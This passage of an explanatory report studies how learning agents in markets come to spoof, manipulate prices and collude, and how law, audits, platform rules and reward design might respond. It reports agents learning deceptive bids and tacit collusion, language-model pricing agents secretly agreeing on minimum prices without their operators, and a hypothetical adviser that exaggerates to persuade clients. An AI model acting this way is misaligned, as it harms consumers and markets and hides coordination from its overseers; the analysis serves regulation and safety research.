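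In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) looked for cases where some of a battery's power was priced too high to sell. He repriced that power at the market price and recalculated the outcome using the market's clearing rules. This showed how much the battery's owner would have gained, after subtracting the value of keeping the energy for later, and how much other batteries would have lost from the resulting lower price.

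The test estimates λ, the weight that a battery's bids give to the profits of other owners' batteries on the same software. In a made-up case, selling more power would earn a battery's owner an extra $100 but cost those other batteries $150. With λ = 0, the battery should sell. If it repeatedly withholds that power in such cases, λ must be at least two thirds.

Eschenbaum's estimate is close to 1, so the bids were set as if rivals' profits mattered almost as much as the owner's own. The effect appeared only in the evening peak and only when one provider managed between roughly 30 and 70 percent of the battery capacity near the market price. The test could have detected the effect below 30 percent but did not. Above 70 percent, there were too few cases to test because a single owner usually dominated.

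He also considered whether hidden costs could explain the result, but they would have to be implausibly large. To check whether any group of batteries would give the same result, he formed 500 comparison groups with different software but similar size, and none fitted as well as the real group. The effect was concentrated in bids submitted within 15 minutes of the sale, when price forecasts are accurate, so it does not depend on information that became available only later. He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year.

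This is stronger evidence than the petrol or rent studies, because the bids are public, the market outcome can be recalculated exactly, and the effect appears with the same software under different owners. It still does not show that the programs learned to protect one another's profits. The providers' code is secret, and the result could come from training, the way the developers set up the programs, or both.

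### Spoofing and learning agents in live trading

People were spoofing long before learning agents could have. Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park studied complete order records from the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts. They found investors placing orders that, given what the exchange disclosed to traders, created a false impression of imbalance in the order book. About half of these orders accompanied day trading, and they tended to target volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies.

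In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay US authorities $920 million over hundreds of thousands of spoof orders its traders placed in metals and Treasury futures from 2008 to 2016. Other spoofers automated the tactic. A US jury convicted one of them, Michael Coscia, in 2015. He had hired a programmer to write his software, so the plan to cancel the orders was his and not something the program discovered. Enforcement figures count only the spoofing that authorities detect and pursue, so they do not measure how common spoofing is.

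Reinforcement learning is used in live markets, but the documented uses are narrow. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it to adjust how long an order must wait before it can trade. The program sets only this waiting time and cannot place or cancel orders. In 2020 Royal Bank of Canada introduced Aiden, a system that uses reinforcement learning to execute clients' large orders. Aiden is closer to Byrd's trader because such a system must decide when and how to trade, but its task is to complete an order at low cost, not to make a profit in any way it can.

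Surveys give little information about how many traders use such systems. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, three quarters were using some form of AI, but the firms described only 2 percent of their uses as fully autonomous. The survey covered uses ranging from fraud detection to customer service and gave no separate figure for learning agents that trade.

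No court or regulator appears to have publicly found that a learning agent taught itself to spoof or collude. The known spoofing cases involve people who intended to spoof, and the rent cases concern a shared vendor.

### Why public data rarely settle the question

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that learned manipulation has not happened, because it would be hard to recognise. Public order data generally do not show who placed an order, and an outsider who cannot connect a spoofer's bid, sale and cancellation sees only ordinary activity. The Korean study was possible because its data identified accounts.

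Firms rarely disclose their pricing software, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. A researcher therefore may not know whether a program learns at all, let alone what reward it received or whether it trained on its rivals' data.

Even complete price records leave out how rivals would respond to an unprovoked price cut, which matters most for the dispute about punishment. If the threat of a price war works, nobody undercuts and no war appears in the data. Prices do fall in real markets, but often because costs or demand have changed, and a rival that follows may be responding to the same change. Researchers can force an unprovoked cut in a simulation, but not in a market they only observe, where they also lack the complete pricing rules that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used to calculate whether undercutting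 would be profitable.

Eschenbaum could calculate the immediate effect of a different bid because the market's rules are public. But he held all other bids fixed, so his test does not show how the other batteries' software would have responded in later rounds.

A researcher who takes part in a market can create the missing deviations. Bramante (2024) did this for a doctoral thesis, using a custom repricing program to compete with commercial ones on Amazon. This kind of experiment can show how a rival's program reacts to a sudden price cut, but someone would still have to examine the software to find out whether it learned that reaction or follows a rule its developer wrote.

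## How the law treats manipulation and collusion by learning agents

An authority that sues a firm can demand the code, training records and internal messages that outside researchers rarely see. It must then apply legal tests written for people, since American spoofing law depends on a trader's intent, and competition law in the United States and Europe depends on some form of agreement or contact between rivals.

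### Intent to cancel

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in American futures markets and defined it as placing an order to buy or sell that the trader means to withdraw before it fills. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, stated in guidance that the trader must intend to cancel when placing the order, so reckless conduct is not spoofing. Congress could have included recklessness, as it did in the neighbouring ban on disorderly trading at the close, which covers "intentional or reckless disregard".

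Prosecutors usually prove intent with messages and testimony. At Michael Coscia's trial, his programmer told the jury that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act like a decoy. Byrd rewarded a learning trader for profit, and nobody asked it to place decoy orders.

An expert witness could still test such a program by switching off its learning, rerunning the market and counting how many large bids it cancels. A high count would not prove spoofing, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. A more revealing test would be to hide the large bids from the other traders and measure how much profit remains. That would show the effect of the bids, but the statute requires intent, which a court would have to find in a person or a company.

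The definition of spoofing covers the large bid placed by Cartea and colleagues' market maker only when a fill would be unwelcome, although a bid meant to complete a round trip misleads other traders in the same way.

The spoofing definition applies to futures and similar contracts. For shares, authorities rely on broader bans on manipulation and fraud, including Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, under which most federal appeals courts accept recklessness in place of intent. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule also covers reckless conduct. A firm that saw its program profiting from large cancelled bids and left it running would be more exposed to liability under these rules than under the spoofing definition. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) treats proof of an intent to deceive as a key challenge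 when an algorithm develops the pattern by itself.

### Manipulation with real trades

The agents trained by Tsaknaki and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues made money from trades that went through, so the spoofing ban would not apply to them. It is uncertain whether any other American rule would. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, describe a sharp split among federal courts over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

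In 2018 the CFTC lost a case of this type against the trading firm DRW. DRW had placed bids that affected a daily settlement price, which determined payments on contracts it held. A federal judge found that the CFTC had not shown the resulting prices to be artificial. DRW had been willing to trade at the prices it bid. Manipulation might be easier to prosecute if a program learned to overpay for shares to move a benchmark, as in the simulation by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, because its purchases would make no sense without the contract that pays out on the benchmark.

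### The European test of effects

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers those that secure an artificial price. Its examples include placing and cancelling orders through "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies" with one of these effects. A trader can escape by showing legitimate reasons and conformity with a market practice that the regulator has accepted, but the authority does not have to prove intent. (Intent matters for criminal penalties, which a separate directive requires only for serious, intentional cases.)

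This test fits the simulated agents much better. Both of the market maker's large bids give a false signal, whatever the reason for placing them. The test might also catch the traders that Byrd guided away from spoofing, because the traders who read the order book continued to lose heavily even though the guided traders scored low on his detector. Creating an artificial price also meets the test, so the article could cover agents that manipulate with real trades.

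An authority still has to notice the conduct and link it to a firm, and a fine deters the firm only if it can foresee what its program will do and change that behavior. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under the Market Abuse Regulation can fail to deter manipulation by AI because autonomous trading programs are opaque.

### Who is responsible for what a program learns?

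Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman argue that manipulation law may fail for learning agents. A developer may have wanted profit and never thought of spoofing, while the program that places the false bids is not a legal person and has no intent that a court would recognise. A firm could then keep the gains from conduct that would be illegal if an employee had planned it. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, also describes manipulation doctrine in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) as built around "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", and he thinks AI agents directly threaten that construction.

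An intent test could even reward ignorance, since a firm that never examines its program's orders leaves less evidence that anyone knew about them.

One reply is to hold firms responsible for deploying the program, whatever they intended it to do. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, took roughly this position in 2024, independently of the Davis Polk argument. He wanted traders to test AI models extensively against each other before using them and to make the models comply with the spirit of regulation as well as its letter, according to Kitco's *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (2024). Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that heads of trading will be responsible if anything goes wrong.

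Liability without intent has precedents. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, without having to show that anybody had meant to disrupt trading. EU law likewise requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to be able to shut them down.

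Such duties work best for failures that are obvious once they occur. Knight's program lost money, so the firm had good reason to fix it, whereas learned spoofing is profitable and testers will find it only if they know what to look for. A rule that requires testing therefore needs to specify the test. For example, it could require firms to measure how other traders' losses change when the program's unfilled orders are visible.

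The intent test remains useful against people who manipulate on purpose. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman calls "supercharged manipulation" likely because existing manipulators will adopt the latest tools. But such manipulators could try to blame the learning process, and the authority would then need training records to show that they chose the reward, the actions or the final program in order to manipulate the market.

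### High prices without agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so high prices alone do not violate it. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Article 101 of the EU treaty is slightly broader because it also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation without reaching a full agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice allows each firm to adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. The court accepts parallel prices as proof of a concerted practice only when nothing else plausibly explains them.

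This restraint exists partly because a remedy would be hard to design. Every seller in a small market takes its rivals' prices into account, and a court can't sensibly order a manager to ignore them.

On the facts of the experiment, Calvano and colleagues' sellers broke neither law, because each observed public prices and chose its own. The long dispute over whether they really punish price cuts doesn't change this. A pair playing win-stay, lose-shift has a working reward-punishment scheme, but the law treats it the same as a pair that never discovered that undercutting is profitable. Dou and colleagues' speculators fall outside both sets of rules, since they made no agreement and placed no false orders.

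The law treats pricing software differently when people agree to use it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. Firms that agreed to give their programs only their own past prices, which Eschenbaum and colleagues found made collusion more robust, would also risk liability for that agreement. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game are harder to classify because they agreed on minimum prices in private messages without their operators' involvement. It is unsettled whether a court would treat such messages as an agreement between the firms.

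Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing programs with certain properties, such as rules that reward high prices and punish low ones. An authority can inspect a program or feed it test prices, whereas it can't observe a manager's reasoning. The audits of Q-learners show that such testing is possible but that the result depends on the test. The price wars that follow price rises make it difficult to define punishment in a way that covers the right programs.

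### RealPage and the new state laws

The best-known American cases involve competitors that share a vendor. In its November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on private data only if that data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that had limited rent cuts or aligned rents between competitors, and to accept a monitor. It did not admit wrongdoing. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen landlords and managers had agreed by late 2025 to pay over $141 million in total.

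Competitors are not liable merely because they use the same vendor's pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had separately licensed the same software. The court held that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. The plaintiffs were no longer arguing that the hotels had agreed with each other or pooled confidential data.

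California and New York both changed their laws in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence a price. The data need not be private, so two sellers who bought the same Q-learning program could both be using a common pricing algorithm. But the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm only as part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces another person to adopt its recommendations, and independent learners do neither.

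The bill may still affect them indirectly. It lets a lawsuit proceed even if the complaint contains no facts that tend to rule out independent action, so a plaintiff could more easily reach the stage where the firms must hand over their software and records.

New York's law, which applies only to homes, prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending terms. A landlord violates the law by doing this knowingly or with reckless disregard, and the law treats the conduct as an unlawful agreement even if the landlords never spoke to each other. Read literally, the law might cover a landlord whose own program learns from several rivals' advertised rents, although the legislature was mainly concerned with shared services like RealPage's.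 RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

| Rule | Main requirement | Two sellers learning independently from public prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreement | Not covered |
| EU treaty, Article 101 | Agreement or concerted practice | Not covered |
| RealPage settlement | Limits on one vendor's data and software | Not covered |
| California | Common algorithm, plus conspiracy or coercion | Not covered, even with the same product |
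| New York | Software that combines several landlords' data | Possibly covered, for rents only |

### Auditing prices for regret

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed an audit that avoids the question of whether sellers agreed to collude. The auditor uses a seller's record of prices and sales to calculate the seller's regret, which is the profit it missed by not charging other prices. The audit uses a strict version of regret, close to swap regret. A seller passes if it responds well to the market and fails if its regret is persistently high.

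If both sellers in the standard market charge 1.775, each earns 0.322 a round. Against a rival at 1.775, a seller would maximize its profit for a single round by charging about 1.60, earning 0.353. Each seller's regret is therefore 0.031 a round, or about 10 percent of its profit. Regret is zero at the competitive price.

The audit treats the rival's prices as given, so a seller cannot use the threat of a price war to justify a high price. It flags both sellers that avoid cutting prices for fear of retaliation and sellers that have never learned that a lower price would earn them more. This is useful to an authority that cannot tell the two apart, but it also means a firm can fail the audit through incompetence.

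The auditor also needs to know the seller's cost and how much it would have sold at other prices. If each unit cost 1.35 instead of 1, then 1.775 would be the best response and regret would be zero, so a seller that can plausibly claim the higher cost passes the audit. And if a program has charged 1.775 for a year, there is no recent evidence of what it would have sold at 1.60. Hartline and colleagues propose that sellers vary their prices slightly at random, and they calculate how much data an accurate audit needs.

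The support for the audit is mainly mathematical. An authority would have to audit every important seller in the market, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that one seller meeting the strict standard is not enough to bring prices down. It would also have to choose how much regret to tolerate. In the earlier example of a weekly price-setter facing a fast rival, the slow seller has a regret of about 1.6 percent of its profit merely because it knows that the rival will follow its price. A very strict audit would fail that seller, although the seller has neither agreed to anything nor punished anyone.

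### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can change how much a seller gains by cutting its price. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest used theory and simulated Q-learners to study rules that make sellers with lower prices more visible to buyers.

In the standard market, a seller that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn at most 0.41 in that round. If the platform showed buyers only the cheaper seller, the undercutting seller could charge about 1.80 and earn 0.55. This makes undercutting more tempting, but it also increases the threat of retaliation, because a rival that goes lower in the next round takes all the buyers. Johnson and colleagues therefore also consider a rule that gives a seller that has cut its price an advantage in later rounds, so a rival cannot win back the prominent position just by matching that price.

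In theory, such platform rules can lower prices even when sellers are extremely patient and try to collude. In the simulations, they benefited buyers and sometimes the platform, but the larger gains tended to require the rule that takes past prices into account and treats sellers unequally. The rules don't require a new law on agreement, and the platform doesn't need to know the sellers' costs or inspect their software.

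The rules also have a drawback, since hiding a seller removes a product that some buyers prefer. They only work where a platform controls what buyers see. Amazon could adopt one, but no comparable intermediary controls which petrol stations drivers see.

### Retraining and separation

A court could order firms to retrain their programs or to stop training them together. The rematching experiments suggest that either order would lower prices only temporarily, because Q-learners that keep learning rebuild most of their excess profit with a new partner. After a single order to retrain, prices could still stay lower for a long time in a market where they change hourly.

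Training the programs separately does not reliably prevent high prices either, since Luo and colleagues found equilibria with high prices among programs from separate training runs. Separation would help even less with language models, which reached high prices in Lee's experiment although they came from different companies. Ordering separate training makes most sense when competitors share a vendor, because the order can also stop the flow of private data. Eschenbaum's battery study suggests that this matters most where one provider manages a large but not dominant share of capacity.

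### What financial authorities said in 2026

Central banks discussed instability more than manipulation in 2026. In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what AI would do. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she described the Bank as proactive. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trades at once.

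Breeden went further in her June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). She judged that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents reacting alike could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. She also conceded that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve every action. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Phoebe Seers of Reuters read this as a possible change of policy, contrasting it with years of insistence that existing rules were sufficient.

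Breeden suggested two safeguards that are relevant to learned manipulation, although she did not discuss manipulation or collusion. The first was to include public policy objectives in what agents maximise. Byrd tried a narrow version of this by reducing his trader's reward for suspicious sequences, with mixed results. The second was a switch that could limit or stop trading across the market. That would help in a crash, but the collusion that Dou and colleagues found would probably never trigger it, because that collusion makes prices respond less to news.

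Jonathan Hall has been more direct about collusion, warning by November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In October 2025 he had told Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

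The Financial Policy Committee also found that month that harm could arise even when each system works as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee had so far seen only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent of respondents to the full survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so the share of firms with autonomous trading agents could be much smaller.

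The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which places AI portfolio managers in a simulated market. The stated aim is to learn which design features lead agents to herd, but the simulation could also test for collusion if the researchers compared the agents' trades with a competitive benchmark.

Testing before use cannot cover everything that agents learn afterwards. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose continuous monitoring at four levels: controls beside each model, oversight within the firm, regulators' agents that monitor anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors. The regulators' level is the most relevant to collusion, because each firm's records can look normal even when the firms' combined behaviour reveals a pattern. It would also give authorities some of the data that a regret audit needs.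 It has the same weakness Byrd acknowledged in his own spoofing detector, which could discourage only the behaviour it had learned to recognise.

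## Whether limiting the task limits the influence on others

Monitoring would matter less if developers could make an agent harmless by keeping its task small. Drexler argues that bounding tasks does much to make agents harmless, though he is more cautious about tasks that involve people.

### The argument for bounded tasks

Drexler is answering a worry, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a capable system with almost any goal would also try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A program that has to translate one sentence gains nothing from existing next week, so planning for next week would waste effort, and stronger optimisation should remove such planning. His argument is strongest when the objective also penalises resource use and unintended effects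 that matter to people.

Advising a client is one of Drexler's examples of a task that involves people. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if the client follows it. An honest description persuades the client half the time, and an exaggerated one 90 percent of the time. If developers reward the adviser for actual results, it earns 50 on average by being honest and 90 by exaggerating. If they reward it for the results the plan would have if accepted, it earns 100 either way and gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear. He also describes a reinforcement-learning system that has internet access and is trained to maximise the flow of money into an account. It might bet that a price will fall and then manipulate the news to make it fall.

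The market agents combine features of the translator and the money-maximiser. They have few actions and a narrow reward, but that reward is money, and the amount depends on other participants. Byrd's trader paid a small fee for each request to the exchange, which charged it for resource use, but nothing for the losses it caused. The experiments therefore test what happens when the task is small but the objective ignores the agent's effects on others.

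### The path from an action to a profit

A simple diagram covers both markets, with each arrow standing for a direct causal influence:

- action → others' beliefs → others' orders or prices → profit
- action → profit

The second line includes, for example, the fee for placing an order or the extra sales from a lower price. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to work out which variables an agent could gain by influencing. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if its influence on X, taken separately from everything else it does, changes its expected reward. In symbols, let U be the total reward and U_{X_d} the reward when X alone takes the value it would have had under action d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

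E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action through X to the reward. Whether the incentive is present, and how strong it is, depends on the model's numerical values. In Wang and colleagues' larger market, for instance, the path through traders' beliefs existed, but spoofing raised profit by only 9 percent.

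In the spoof described at the start, the trader bought 100 shares at 10.02, placed a large bid, and sold at 10.05 for a profit of 3 dollars. If the trader took the same actions but the other traders forecast as if the large bid were not there, the best bid would stay at 10.00 and the trader would lose 2 dollars. The influence on their forecasts is worth 5 dollars, so the trader has an instrumental control incentive over those forecasts.

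For a price cut, the "belief" is whatever determines the rival's next price, such as the last pair of prices and the entries in the rival's table. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, a seller cut its price from 1.78 to 1.66. In the next round it charged 1.58, its rival charged 1.54, and the seller earned 0.246. If the rival had stayed at 1.78, the seller would have earned 0.355 at the same price of 1.58. The cut's effect on the rival therefore cost the seller 0.109 in that round. Here the seller has an incentive not to cut its price, because it gains by keeping the rival's price high.

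The diagram describes the market, not the agent's program, so neither agent needs a model of anyone's beliefs. Byrd's trader learned to spoof without observing a forecast. It also did not need a goal outside the market, because influencing the forecast was a way to increase the profit it was already maximising.

An incentive is also different from an intention. An instrumental control incentive concerns what would benefit an optimal policy, while *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates intention to the reasons an agent chose its policy. Evidence of the incentive would therefore not establish the intent to cancel orders that American spoofing law requires.

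### Four ways to shrink the task

Developers can limit a task in several ways, which affect the path through other participants differently:

| Limit | Effect on the path | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer actions | Can remove the action that starts it | Ended detectable spoofing; did not prevent collusion with two prices |
| Shorter horizon | Leaves out rewards that arrive later | Lowered prices for some learners but not others |
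| Less memory | Hides information from the agent | Near-competitive prices with no memory; sometimes more robust collusion with a little |
| Learning switched off | Fixes how each agent responds | High prices lasted with the training partner but not with new ones |

Byrd's restricted trader, which could not place passive bids, showed no sign of spoofing and earned somewhat less than his hand-written honest rule. But that rule never placed passive bids either, so the comparison may understate how much the restriction reduces earnings.

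The restriction worked because a trader can do its job without displaying bids that it may cancel. A seller, however, has to set a price, and even with only two prices to choose from, many of den Boer and colleagues' sellers learned to punish price cuts. Tsaknaki and colleagues' trading agent could only buy and sell, yet it learned to profit from its own effect on the price. Removing actions is a good safeguard when the harmful action is separate from the useful ones, as it was for Byrd's trader.

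Shortening a trading agent's horizon would not prevent spoofing without also preventing ordinary trading, because a spoof takes no longer than an ordinary purchase and sale. Byrd's trader received its reward when it sold, so a horizon too short to include the benefit of a false bid would also exclude the benefit of buying shares. Drexler's time limits are meant to remove the value of planning for the distant future, but Cartea and colleagues' market maker could profit from a false bid within seconds.

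In the pricing game, a seller that cares only about the current round has no incentive to influence its rival, because both choose their prices at the same time. Calvano and colleagues' impatient sellers set nearly competitive prices, but Asker and colleagues' sellers charged high prices while maximising only current profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute these high prices to what the learning procedure fails to evaluate. Although neither seller was rewarded for influencing its rival, each seller's price still changed what the rival learned, and so the rival's later prices.

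An agent can still affect a variable that is hidden from it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an incentive to control a variable from an incentive to respond to it, which exists when every optimal policy reacts to the variable. In Dou and colleagues' study, removing the last price from the speculators' memory ended collusion when noise was low, because their strategy depended on reacting to that price. But in Eschenbaum and colleagues' study, hiding only the rival's price helped collusion survive a change of partner when costs were high.

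Drexler argues that fixed functions cannot collude adaptively, because they cannot negotiate or change their behaviour to suit another agent's purpose. A Q-table that has stopped learning is a fixed function, but it may have adapted to its partner during training. After learning was switched off, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers kept prices high with their training partners but not with sellers from other training runs. Against nine scripted rivals, the sellers' average collusion index was about 0.16, ranging from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

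Freezing pricing programs helps against collusion mainly when developers also train them separately, and the evidence for this comes from programs that use Q-tables. Language models also have fixed weights while they set prices, but they can still adapt through the price history and their own notes, so they are not fixed functions in Drexler's sense.

Freezing should do even less against spoofing, because a spoofer only needs traders who read the order book in roughly the way it has learned to exploit, not a partner that trained with it.

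### Rewards that leave out a path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing what counts towards the reward. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily cause harm. One of their examples is the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. The method has three steps:

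1. Choose the delicate variable, such as other traders' forecasts.
2. Choose a default action, such as placing no large bid, and estimate how the variable would develop after it.
3. Score every action by the reward it would earn if the variable developed in that way regardless of what the agent did.

Under a path-specific objective, the large bid in the spoofing example no longer gets credit for the rise to 10.05. The score uses 10.00, the price there would have been without the bid, so the round trip loses 2 dollars. Byrd's guidance reduced the reward only for sequences that his detector recognised, whereas a path-specific objective removes the gain from misleading the forecasters even if the trader mixes its false bids with other actions. The reward for Drexler's adviser likewise leaves out the path through the client's decision to accept.

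The trader must still respond to other participants, because a program that ignored new prices would be useless. If others raise their bids to 10.05 because of news about the company, selling at 10.05 is ordinary trading. The objective allows this because it takes the current state of the market as given and excludes only the effect of the trader's next actions on the forecasts.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the difference with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person and collects a reward of 10. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as delicate takes the long route for a reward of 1. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, this agent takes the short route, even when its own random action caused the fall. A trader with such an objective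 could therefore still profit after accidentally misleading the market, but it would have no reason to mislead the market on purpose.

Choosing the delicate variable can be awkward in a market. In the earlier example of price impact, buying eight shares one at a time costs 832 dollars because the price rises from 100 to 108. If the objective held the whole price fixed at 100, the trader would expect to pay only 804. A trader that valued the shares at 103 dollars each, or 824 in total, would then expect to gain 20 dollars but lose 8. A developer could avoid this by leaving out only the effect of unfilled orders on forecasts, but manipulation through completed trades would still be profitable.

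For a seller, the delicate variable could be the rival's future prices. If both sellers charge 1.78 and each scores its options as if the other will stay there, a price of about 1.60 scores highest. Both therefore cut their prices, and further cuts take them towards the competitive price of 1.473. The threat of a price war no longer deters them because it does not enter the score. High prices could still arise from mistaken estimates, as they did for the sellers that maximised only current profit, unless the program also calculated the score for prices it had not tried.

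Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to cause harm. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective made users' preferences change more slowly with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

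The default course of events is also hard to estimate. Experiments alone generally cannot identify effects over more than one step, although a simulation can provide them under further assumptions. Byrd could calculate what his order-book readers would have done without a false bid because he wrote their rules. A trading firm would have to model its competitors' forecasts, and errors in that model would carry over into the reward.

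### The case that the limits worked

Much of the market evidence fits Drexler's view. The agents did not seek resources or try to preserve themselves, and better optimisation improved their trading or pricing without widening their aims. Drexler also never claimed that a narrow task alone makes a system safe. An objective that penalised Byrd's trader for other traders' losses would have come closer to meeting his conditions.

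He lists circumstances that favour collusion: few participants, similar designs and objectives, and repeated decisions that everyone can observe. He had advanced question-answering systems in mind, but Calvano and colleagues' sellers fit the list closely. Collusion often weakened when researchers changed those circumstances by adding sellers or giving frozen sellers new partners. Removing a few actions kept Byrd's trader from spoofing. On this reading, the tasks in these experiments were poorly designed, and better design can fix them.

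This is a fair reading of the agents' conduct inside the markets, but their lack of wider goals is weak evidence that limiting the task limits their influence on others. The sellers chose from a table whose only columns were 15 prices, so they could not have tried to acquire more computing power even if it would have raised their profit.

Designers also need to know which means of influence to remove. Byrd had already written a spoofing program when he chose which actions to remove. Hiding the rival's price made some collusion more robust, though it might have seemed an equally sensible precaution. Drexler's limits restrict an objective's reach in space, time and scope, but other traders and rival sellers fall within those limits because their orders and prices help determine the reward.
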